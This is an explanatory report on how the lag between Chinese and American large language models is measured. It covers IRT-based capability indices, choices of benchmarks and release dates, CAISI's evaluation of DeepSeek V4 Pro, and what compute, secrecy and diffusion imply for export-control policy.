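# How far Chinese AI models trail American ones, and what the lag says about the source of the lead

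## What is being measured, and three explanations of the American lead

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest ones. In a comparison from around the start of 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, found that every model at the top of its capability index since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The size of that lag matters to governments as well as engineers, because the US government has been restricting the chips that Chinese developers can use for four years. The cause of the lag matters more, because a policy that protects one kind of lead may not protect another.

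### Models, laboratories and tests

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached by a given date. A model can therefore drop off the frontier without changing. Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September on an index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis because newer models had passed it, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

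A model's parameters, also called weights, are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private, so customers can use the model only through a service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and adapt them.

The main American laboratories are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok), which some 2026 reports call SpaceXAI, and Meta (Llama). The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai, also called Zhipu (GLM), and the phone maker Xiaomi (MiMo). DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) explains that American companies have mostly kept their leading models closed, while many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. But openness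 matches country only loosely. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and Alibaba has sold Qwen3-Max only through its own service. Many published estimates compare open models with closed ones, which is close to comparing China with the United States but not the same.

Developers build a model in two stages. Pretraining gives the model its basic capabilities and takes a great deal of computing power. Post-training then refines how it handles particular tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

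Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a method yields per unit of training compute, rises as methods improve. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates from 809 models that progress shared across the field raised it 7.5-fold between the study's first period, which ended in September 2023, and its last, which began in July 2024. A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last to reach the same score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

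Training the final model is only one use of a laboratory's chips. Most compute spending goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and serving customers takes a further share. To compare laboratories with different hardware, analysts convert their chips into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as science questions with known answers or software bugs the model has to fix. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. Many benchmarks are public, so developers can train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident. Evaluators guard against this with held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are not public.

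No single test covers general capability, so some organisations combine many tests into one score. They often borrow from item response theory (IRT), a statistical model first developed for examinations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, as it explained in an evaluation of a DeepSeek model (CAISI, 2026). It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks the models get right and wrong. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach to combine results from many benchmarks into one score for each model.

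### Points, months and forecasts

People use the word "gap" for quantities with different units. A score gap is the difference between two models on a benchmark or index, in points or per cent. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index relied on a score gap when it called the distance between American and Chinese models "effectively closed". The gap was 2.7% in March 2026, with Anthropic's best model ahead, as Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reported.

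The lag is how long ago the American frontier had the capability that the best Chinese model has now. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* gave both a performance gap and a lag for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai announced in June 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 was about 17% better on average across benchmark tasks, and a Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out roughly four months earlier.

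The same score gap means a longer lag when frontier scores rise slowly than when they rise quickly. When the best models already pass almost every task on a test, a gap of two or three points may represent many months of progress. An index with no ceiling, such as the ECI, avoids this problem. In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the closed frontier on the ECI by an average of 8 points and four months. Epoch likens 8 points to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

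A measured lag also applies only to the skills tested. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of the index limited to cybersecurity and found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 12 points a year, while the follower gains 8. The leader was at the follower's present level six months ago, so the lag is six months, but the follower will need nine months to gain 6 points, so the forward-looking lag is nine months. If both improve at steady rates, the two lags are equal only when those rates are the same.

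The difference can be large. Just after Kimi K3 launched, the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated that K3 lagged by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Trend lines fitted to the same index suggested that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, until March 2027, a lag of eleven months with a 90% band of about nine to fourteen. This second figure is much less certain because it extends a trend into the future and relies on an estimated index score for Mythos Preview. When analysts write "lag" without qualification, they usually mean the backward-looking figure, which needs no forecast.

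Claims about the present lead differ widely. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. Eleven weeks later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened with the claim that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone".

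### Three explanations

A compute-bound lead comes from having more computing capacity. With more chips, a laboratory can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, although the models they studied date from March 2025 or earlier and their main results depend on a single benchmark.

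A secrets-bound lead exists because the leader knows methods the follower does not. These may be training recipes, ways of choosing and cleaning data, or unpublished engineering practices. Outsiders cannot observe these methods directly and have to infer them from models that perform better than their compute would predict. Mertens and colleagues found such advantages, with differences between companies accounting for 14–18% of the variation in performance across models. They mattered more for small, efficient models than at the frontier. This is an imprecise measure of secrets, since a company with better engineers or better data would show the same advantage.

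Rapid diffusion means that methods and capability spread quickly to others. Laboratories publish papers and weights, researchers change employers, and a rival that learns something is possible can often reproduce it from public hints. Another channel is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a more capable one. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said in Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026) that American laboratories use enormous amounts of compute at the frontier, and Chinese developers can learn from the resulting systems.

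Compute and secrets are both reasons for a lag to exist. Diffusion is a reason for the lag to be short, so it can hold alongside either of them. In a thought experiment from the Epoch AI essay, a follower understands all of a leader's methods on the day a new model comes out. Even with knowledge spreading that fast, the follower would still lag, because it would need a new training run, lasting perhaps three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

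The effects of compute and secrets are hard to separate. Testing a new method takes experiments, and some methods work well only at large scale, so a laboratory with more chips will probably discover more that is worth keeping secret. Scarce compute can also encourage discovery. DeepSeek has produced well-known methods under tight hardware limits, and a laboratory with a small budget has more reason to try a risky idea that could save compute. Epoch AI still thinks it more likely that the laboratories with the most compute find new methods faster.

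### What depends on the answer

Chip export controls are the policy with the most at stake. The United States imposed its first broad controls in October 2022 and added restrictions in 2023 and 2024 (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, extends the controls beyond chip shipments to computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

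If the American lead depends on compute, export controls protect it and loopholes weaken that protection. Chris McGuire took this position in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), crediting the controls with helping to secure a lead of about seven months and arguing that closing the loopholes would extend it to years. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because even a cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations it catalogued. Both claims could be true, since inventing a method may take far less compute than training a frontier model with it.

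If the American lead depends on secrets, attention would shift to how well the laboratories guard their code and training records, what they let staff publish, and what knowledge researchers take to a new employer. Distillation calls for a different defence because it works through a model's answers, which the developer sells. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way, The Korea Times reported. Jessica Brandt, writing alongside McGuire, had already suggested sanctions and trade restrictions against companies that do so. Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains and credits changes to the model's architecture.

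Measures against distillation and limits on chips also affect different stages of a model's development, a distinction Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Blocking distillation affects post-training, so it would slow the updates that some Chinese laboratories release between major models. Cutting off rented computing power would hinder the large pretraining runs that produce the major models.

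Rules on open publication matter most if diffusion keeps the lag short. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the United States does not restrict the export of open-weight models, so Chinese developers can build on weights that American laboratories trained with chips China cannot easily buy. Tighter American rules could close that channel, but they would not govern what Chinese laboratories publish. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but likewise cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from releasing weights it has already trained. Less openness would also hurt American developers, who read Chinese papers and study Chinese open models.

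To tell the explanations apart, an analyst must first measure the lag. This means converting scores and release dates into months and deciding which tests to trust, then plotting the lag from 2023 onwards. Next, the analyst must count the compute on each side. The analyst can then work out what each explanation predicts, such as whether the lag should widen when the compute gap does, or how soon a new method should appear in Chinese models, and test those predictions against the record.

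## Turning benchmark scores and release dates into months

Converting test results into a lag takes two steps. The analyst first uses a statistical model to place every AI model on a common scale of ability, then compares the dates when American and Chinese models reached the same point on that scale. Both steps involve choices, some of which change the result by several months.

### From right and wrong answers to a score

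IRT starts from a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each task. Each cell records whether the model solved the task. Unlike a simple percentage, IRT does not count an easy task and a hard one equally. CAISI uses the simplest version:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and p is the probability that the model solves the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower.

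Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so fitting software starts with guesses. It calculates every model's chance of success on every task and adjusts the guesses until those chances match the table as closely as possible. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

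Under this formula, the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e raised to the power θ − δ. Adding a given amount to a model's ability therefore multiplies its odds by the same factor on every task. On the scale CAISI used in its preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten, and a 200-point increase multiplies them by the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

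For example, two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,260 and 999 in CAISI's spring 2026 tests. The 261-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(261/400), or about 4.5. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve a task 82% of the time if Opus 4.6 solves it half the time, and 98% of the time if Opus 4.6 solves it 90% of the time. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 32 percentage points on the harder task and 8 on the easier one.

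The score still depends on how the analyst weights the tests. CAISI weighted its five domains equally (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and did the same for the benchmarks within each domain. Without such a rule, a domain with thousands of short questions would far outweigh one with a few dozen long projects.

The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, which scaling01 explains in words and which the standard two-parameter formula expresses as:

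expected score = σ(α(θ − δ))

The difficulty δ is the ability at which a model would score 50% on the benchmark. The slope α describes how sharply scores rise around that level. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, a model with an ability of 155 should score 62% if the slope is 0.1 and 88% if it is 0.4. A steep benchmark separates models near its difficulty well, but models far above that level all score close to 100%.

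Anthropic has adopted a version of this index, and scaling01 uses it for a real example. GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, has a difficulty slightly below 130 on Anthropic's scale. The fitted model predicts a score just under 50% for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, which actually scored 50.4%.

Epoch fixes its ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because slopes differ between benchmarks, one ECI point does not correspond to a fixed change in odds. ECI points therefore can't be converted into CAISI points by a constant factor, and the two scales have only months as a common unit.

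Both systems can score a model that hasn't taken every test, but the score is less certain when there are few results. CAISI estimated Kimi K3's cybersecurity ability from one benchmark with 41 tasks, so it gave the model a wider confidence interval than the others. Scores also change as more results come in. scaling01 calculated an ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3 from the benchmarks available just after its launch. In Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, its ECI was 157.3.

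Both systems also reduce a model's ability to a single number. If a Chinese model matches recent American models at coding but only much older ones at mathematics, its overall score falls in between, and the lag calculated from that score may be wrong for both skills.

### Three ways to read off a lag

Laboratories release models weeks or months apart, and a Chinese model almost never scores exactly the same as an American one. Analysts deal with this in three main ways.

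One method is to find the frontier models that score just above and just below the Chinese model. The weaker one came out earlier, so counting from its release overstates the lag, while counting from the stronger one's release understates it. For Kimi K3, scaling01 used GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Counting from those dates to K3's announcement on 16 July gives scaling01's range of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

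Interpolating between the two models gives a figure that is sensitive to K3's exact score. Using K3's early score, which was only just above GPT-5.3 Codex's, scaling01 interpolated a lag of 5.27 months. In Epoch's September data, K3 is almost midway between the same two models, which lowers the interpolated lag to about 4.9 months but leaves the range unchanged.

The width of the range depends on the American release schedule. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute used this kind of matching on 70 tests of narrow cybersecurity skills. The institute found that GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed somewhere between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Counting back from V4 Pro's release on 24 April 2026 to the releases of those two models gives a lag of 5.0 to 8.5 months.

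Matching can also go wrong if the American neighbour was not at the frontier when it came out. On the ECI, Claude Opus 4.5 scored the same as GPT-5, which had come out three and a half months before it. A Chinese model that equals Opus 4.5 on that index has therefore reached the frontier of August 2025, and an analyst who counts from Opus 4.5's release in November would make the lag three and a half months too short. (On cybersecurity alone the order may differ, since the AI Security Institute was able to place a model between the two.)

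Another approach fits a straight line through each country's best models and measures the horizontal distance between the lines. If the American line rises by b points a year and the Chinese line is g points below it, the lag in months is 12 × g/b. This method uses many models, so no single release date determines the result. scaling01 prefers it for that reason, and because it is not biased towards the neighbour above or below. For July 2026, the method gave a lag of 6.1 months, longer than either figure from K3's neighbours.

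A trend line fitted to years of models is slow to show a change of pace. If K3 marked the start of faster Chinese progress, the line would hardly show it, and scaling01 accepts that the method could put K3 at a disadvantage. The American pace has already changed once. Epoch AI finds that the frontier gained 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first of them appeared. A single line through both periods would give the wrong conversion for each, since a 7-point gap equaled 14 months at the old pace and equals six at the new one.

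In its own comparisons, Epoch calculates a lag for each date. It takes the best Chinese (or open-weight) model released by then and finds the last date on which the frontier was no better. The lag is the number of days between the two dates, and Epoch averages these daily figures. To decide what counts as "no better," Epoch has used a fixed margin in one comparison and a statistical test in another.

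### Qwen3-Max, counted several ways

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max shows how much these choices matter. In the data behind Epoch AI's US–China comparison, the 24 September 2025 version has an ECI of 145.3. OpenAI's o3 (146.8) was the first American model to exceed that score, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0) was the frontier model just below it.

| Where the count starts | Date | Lag of Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|
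| OpenAI announces o3 | 20 December 2024 | 9.1 months |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 6.0 months |
| OpenAI releases o3 | 16 April 2025 | 5.3 months |

Using o3's release date instead of its announcement date changes the lag by almost four months, far more than the choice of neighbour does. The April release date is the better one to use here, because Epoch's score is for the version released then, and OpenAI may have changed the model after announcing it.

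The uncertainty in the score matters even more. Epoch's interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2. At the bottom of that interval, the first better American model would be OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and the lag would be 9.2 months. At the top, Qwen3-Max would have beaten GPT-5, the best American model then available, and there would have been no lag. The extremes are less likely than the middle, but "five months" is still much more precise than the data for this one model can support.

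Epoch has also revised Qwen3-Max's score down by a point and a half, to 143.8, in its September 2026 data. That moves it below Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it now falls between that model and o1. The range of possible lags widens from 5.3 to 6.0 months to 5.8 to 9.2 months, mostly because no new model took the lead between December 2024 and the end of March 2025.

Alibaba had already reached this level with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which scored only 0.02 points lower than Qwen3-Max. It was released on 25 July 2025, 100 days (3.3 months) after o3. No Chinese model in Epoch's data passed o3 during the rest of 2025, so the lag grew by one day every day. It had reached 5.3 months when Qwen3-Max came out, and Qwen3-Max's slightly higher score did not reduce it. By 26 January 2026 the lag was 9.4 months. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which beat o3 but not GPT-5, and the lag dropped to 5.7 months,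 the time since GPT-5's release.

A chart of the daily lag therefore has a sawtooth shape, with slow climbs and sudden drops. Two analysts can use the same data and disagree because one measured just before a Chinese release and the other just after. The average lag is also longer when measured every day than when measured only on release days. Between July 2025 and January 2026 the daily average was a little over six months, although the first Chinese model at this level had arrived after 3.3 months.

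In an October 2025 comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI averaged the lag over levels of capability instead of over days. It measured how long open models had taken to reach each level the frontier had passed, weighting each level equally. With this method, a long wait for the next release does not add to the lag at levels the follower has already reached. This average measures how long catching up usually takes, whereas the daily average measures how far behind the follower is on a typical day.

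### Why four months and eight points do not match

Epoch's 2026 comparison of open and closed models gives an average lag of four months and an average score gap of 8 points. These figures seem to conflict, because at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take 6.9 months.

Most of the difference comes from the statistical test that Epoch AI used to decide when an open model had caught up. Epoch drew random samples from its full set of benchmark scores, allowing the same score to appear more than once, and refitted the index to each sample. This technique, called the bootstrap, shows how much a model's index score depends on which results are in the data. If the open model scored higher than an earlier frontier model in at least 5% of samples, Epoch treated it as having caught up with that model, because the frontier model was not significantly better.

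This standard is generous, since an open model can be behind in 94% of the samples and still count as level. Epoch reports that the lag would rise from four months to six if the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. The test therefore accounts for about two of the three missing months. The last month is within the margin of error, because Epoch's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or 6.0 to 9.4 months at 14 points a year.

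In practice, the test counts a follower as caught up even if it is still roughly 2.3 ECI points behind, which is about two months of frontier progress. The allowance is larger for models with few benchmark results, because their scores are more uncertain and it is harder to show that any frontier model beats them. This shrinks their measured lag. Under such a test, Qwen3-Max might have counted as level with GPT-5 on its own release day.

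The October 2025 comparison also treated differences that were not significant as ties. Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American open-weight model, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap between open and closed models disappeared for a time. Llama's central score was about 2 points lower, or four months' progress at the pace of 6 points a year that applied then.

Epoch used a simpler rule for its US–China figure, treating two models as equal if their scores are within one point. One point corresponds to about 0.9 months at the recent pace and two months at the earlier one, so the rule shortens the lags of 2023 and early 2024 more than later ones. At today's pace it is still stricter than the statistical test. Epoch's averages of seven months for China and four for open-weight models differ partly because of this rule and partly because they cover different periods. The three-month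 difference therefore doesn't measure how far closed Chinese models trail open ones.

The description of the US–China rule also leaves some doubt about where the count starts. Taken literally, it starts on the last day when the leading American model was no better than the Chinese one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 139.3, came out on 20 January 2025, only 34 days after OpenAI released the clearly better o1, so the lag should have been little more than a month. But Epoch reports that the lag has never been shorter than four months. The lag is 4.3 months if the count starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the frontier model that R1 had overtaken. Epoch therefore probably counted from the release of the American model that the Chinese one had matched or overtaken. For Qwen3-Max, this longer count gives 6.0 months instead of 5.3.

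The choice makes little difference when American models come out every few weeks, but it matters a great deal around a jump like the one from o1-mini to o1, when the frontier stood still for three months and then rose by almost 6 points. There are two defensible ways to count China's lag on 20 January 2025. It was one month if measured from when the frontier moved beyond R1's level, and four months if measured from when the frontier first came near it.

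### Which date counts

A model can have four dates: when the laboratory's staff start using it, when the laboratory announces it, when selected customers get access, and when anyone can use it. The lag grows if we use an earlier date for the American model and shrinks if we use an earlier one for the Chinese model. Epoch also lists two dates for Qwen3-Max, 5 and 24 September 2025, and using the earlier one would cut 19 days from every lag in the table above.

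Claude Mythos Preview is an American example of the problem. Anthropic's staff could use a version of it from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and restricted access to it. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is a smaller model trained from Mythos Preview. The two models had about the same ECI at the time.

The forward-looking lag depends on which of these dates we count from. scaling01's forecast of eleven months for Mythos Preview counts from the announcement. With the same forecast of Chinese progress, the lag is 12.4 months counted from the day Anthropic's staff began using the model and 8.9 months counted from the launch of Fable 5.

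scaling01 chose the April date for the sake of consistency. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the February version was the one that Anthropic later described, and for most other models the date of first internal use is unknown. Using an internal date for the American model and a public date for the Chinese one would exaggerate the lag, because Chinese laboratories also finish their models before releasing them. What matters is the difference between the two delays:

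lag between completion dates = lag between release dates + American delay − Chinese delay

Public release dates make the lag look too short if American laboratories take longer over safety testing than Chinese ones, as scaling01 thinks they do. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in March, while a Chinese laboratory finishes an equally good model in August and releases it in September. The models were released six months apart but finished seven months apart. scaling01 guesses that accounting for longer testing could add a month to the lag.

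The right date depends on the question. The date of general access is the one to use for judging what businesses or criminals can obtain. The date of first internal use is more relevant to which country's laboratories have the better tools for building the next generation of models, but it is often impossible to find.

Unreleased models create a similar problem. Epoch warns that its figures may understate the true gap because the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models. In July 2026 scaling01 suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back models on a larger scale because of legal uncertainty about dangerous cyber, biological or chemical capabilities, and that this made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier. No test results supported this presumption.

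When an American laboratory withholds its best model, the score gap shrinks immediately, because the best public American model is weaker than it would have been. The backward-looking lag does not change until a Chinese model reaches the withheld model's level. Kimi K3's lag, for example, depends on when American models passed K3's level, in February and March 2026, so nothing that OpenAI or Anthropic held back in July could change it. For the same reason, including Mythos Preview made no difference to K3's backward-looking lag in scaling01's analysis. If the American laboratory releases its withheld model three months late, the lag measured at that model's level will be three months shorter than the actual lag in capability. If it never releases the model and a Chinese laboratory is the first to publish one as good, China will appear to have taken the lead.

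In August 2026 OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. GPT-6.1 Astra already existed, so leaving it out of the public record makes OpenAI look less capable than it is. The training pause, by contrast, delayed the capability itself. If the pause shortens the lag in 2027, Chinese laboratories really will be closer behind, though that won't mean they have sped up.

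Trend lines can hide delays in releasing models or in improving them. In Epoch's data, no new model passed Fable 5 between 9 June and 13 August 2026, yet the fitted American line, extended past its last data point, rose by 2.5 points over that period. By mid-August it was 2 points above any model in the data, equivalent to 1.7 months of lag. The line may have been close to American laboratories' real capability if they had better models that they were not releasing, but it was too high if their progress had slowed.

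## Choosing the tests: why the same model looks weeks or months behind

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. The model looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, and about eight months behind on those CAISI ran. Both sets of scores can be accurate, because Chinese models come much closer to American ones on some kinds of task than on others. The measured lag therefore depends heavily on which tasks are chosen.

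### DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests and its own

CAISI compared V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks in five domains. GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the three, Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap OpenAI model. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
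| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | run failed | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
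| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

The three mathematics tests come from school competitions and hardly separate the models. V4 Pro scores within 3 points of GPT-5.5 and ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so a 3-point difference on it is a single problem.

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on three other tests. ARC-AGI-2 has puzzles where the model must infer a rule from a few examples. In PortBench, the model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking challenges. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of them and used IRT to estimate its score on the full set.

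CAISI's IRT model, fitted to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, estimated V4 Pro's ability at 800, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, and 61% of those it solves one time in ten. Given the margins of error on the two scores, the factor could be anywhere from about 11 to 18.

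These odds apply to a single task, and the benchmark averages differ by much less. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, scores of 79% and 46% give odds that differ by a factor of only 4.4. One reason is that a benchmark also includes tasks that both models find easy and tasks that neither can solve, which pull the averages together.

In DeepSeek's results, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found V4 Pro's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The results differ mainly because DeepSeek and CAISI counted different tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, and V4 Pro did worst on benchmarks that DeepSeek left out of its report, including ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond.

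DeepSeek may have trained towards the public tests, which could explain why V4 Pro looks further behind on held-out benchmarks such as PortBench and CAISI's version of ARC-AGI-2, but the scores are weak evidence of this. V4 Pro is 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 16 points behind on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, has nearly the same pair of scores, and Chinese training practices can't explain its drop. V4 Pro is also furthest behind GPT-5.5 on a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond. PortBench may simply be a harder test that separates strong models from weaker ones.

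CAISI had found the same unevenness in older Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported results for three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks. The gaps were widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

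When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored half a point below GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro and a point above it on SMT 2025. But it solved only 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. An analyst who saw only the first two results would have concluded that China had caught up.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in the result. In NIST's announcement of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". CAISI might therefore choose tests that favour American models.

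CAISI responds that it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. This rules out dropping a test after V4 Pro did well on it. It does less to rule out a suite that favoured American models from the start, because CAISI already knew from its 2025 evaluations where Chinese models were weak. However, CAISI has also published results that favour China. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on most tests, whereas in 2025 it had found an American model 35% cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best at similar performance.

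Fixing the tests in advance also doesn't guarantee that the results will be published. In August 2026 Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to explain press reports that CAISI could not publish some of its model assessments. If officials can hold back an evaluation, the published ones may not be a fair sample. CAISI's latest published test of a Chinese model appears to be a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, last updated on 12 August 2026, which covers only cybersecurity.

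Another objection is that outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. A held-out test has to be secret to work, but readers must then trust the evaluator that the tasks and scoring are good. The secrecy also protects the test better against Chinese developers than American ones. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the agency downloads DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and runs them on its own cloud servers, so neither company sees the tasks. It uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it has to send the tasks to servers it doesn't control. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on them.

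CAISI's decision to weight the five domains equally also widens the gap. Abstract reasoning has one test and mathematics has three, so ARC-AGI-2 counts three times as much as each mathematics competition. In a simple average of the table's scores, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 7.7 points if every domain counts equally and by 4.8 if every benchmark does. Weighting benchmarks equally narrows its gap to GPT-5.5 from 20 points to 14. CAISI's ability score is more complicated than a simple average, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

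CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. V4 Pro cost less on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could use, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Price per token is a crude filter because a model with expensive tokens can still cost less overall if it uses few of them. The eight-month lag does not depend on prices, so this weakness does not affect it.

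The best support for an eight-month lag comes from outside the government. In Epoch AI's August 2026 data, V4 Pro has an ECI of 149.7, almost the same as the 150.0 of GPT-5, which was released eight and a half months earlier. Epoch uses a different mix of tests, so CAISI's choice of tests cannot explain the agreement.

V4 Pro may not have been the best Chinese model, however. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and its ECI of 151.4 places it between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, for a lag of 5.0 to 6.4 months. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, so a model it had not evaluated could be better. Kimi K2.6's 1.7-point lead over V4 Pro is well within the margin of error, but measuring by Kimi K2.6 instead shortens China's apparent lag by at least two months.

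### Kimi K3, from first place to seven months behind

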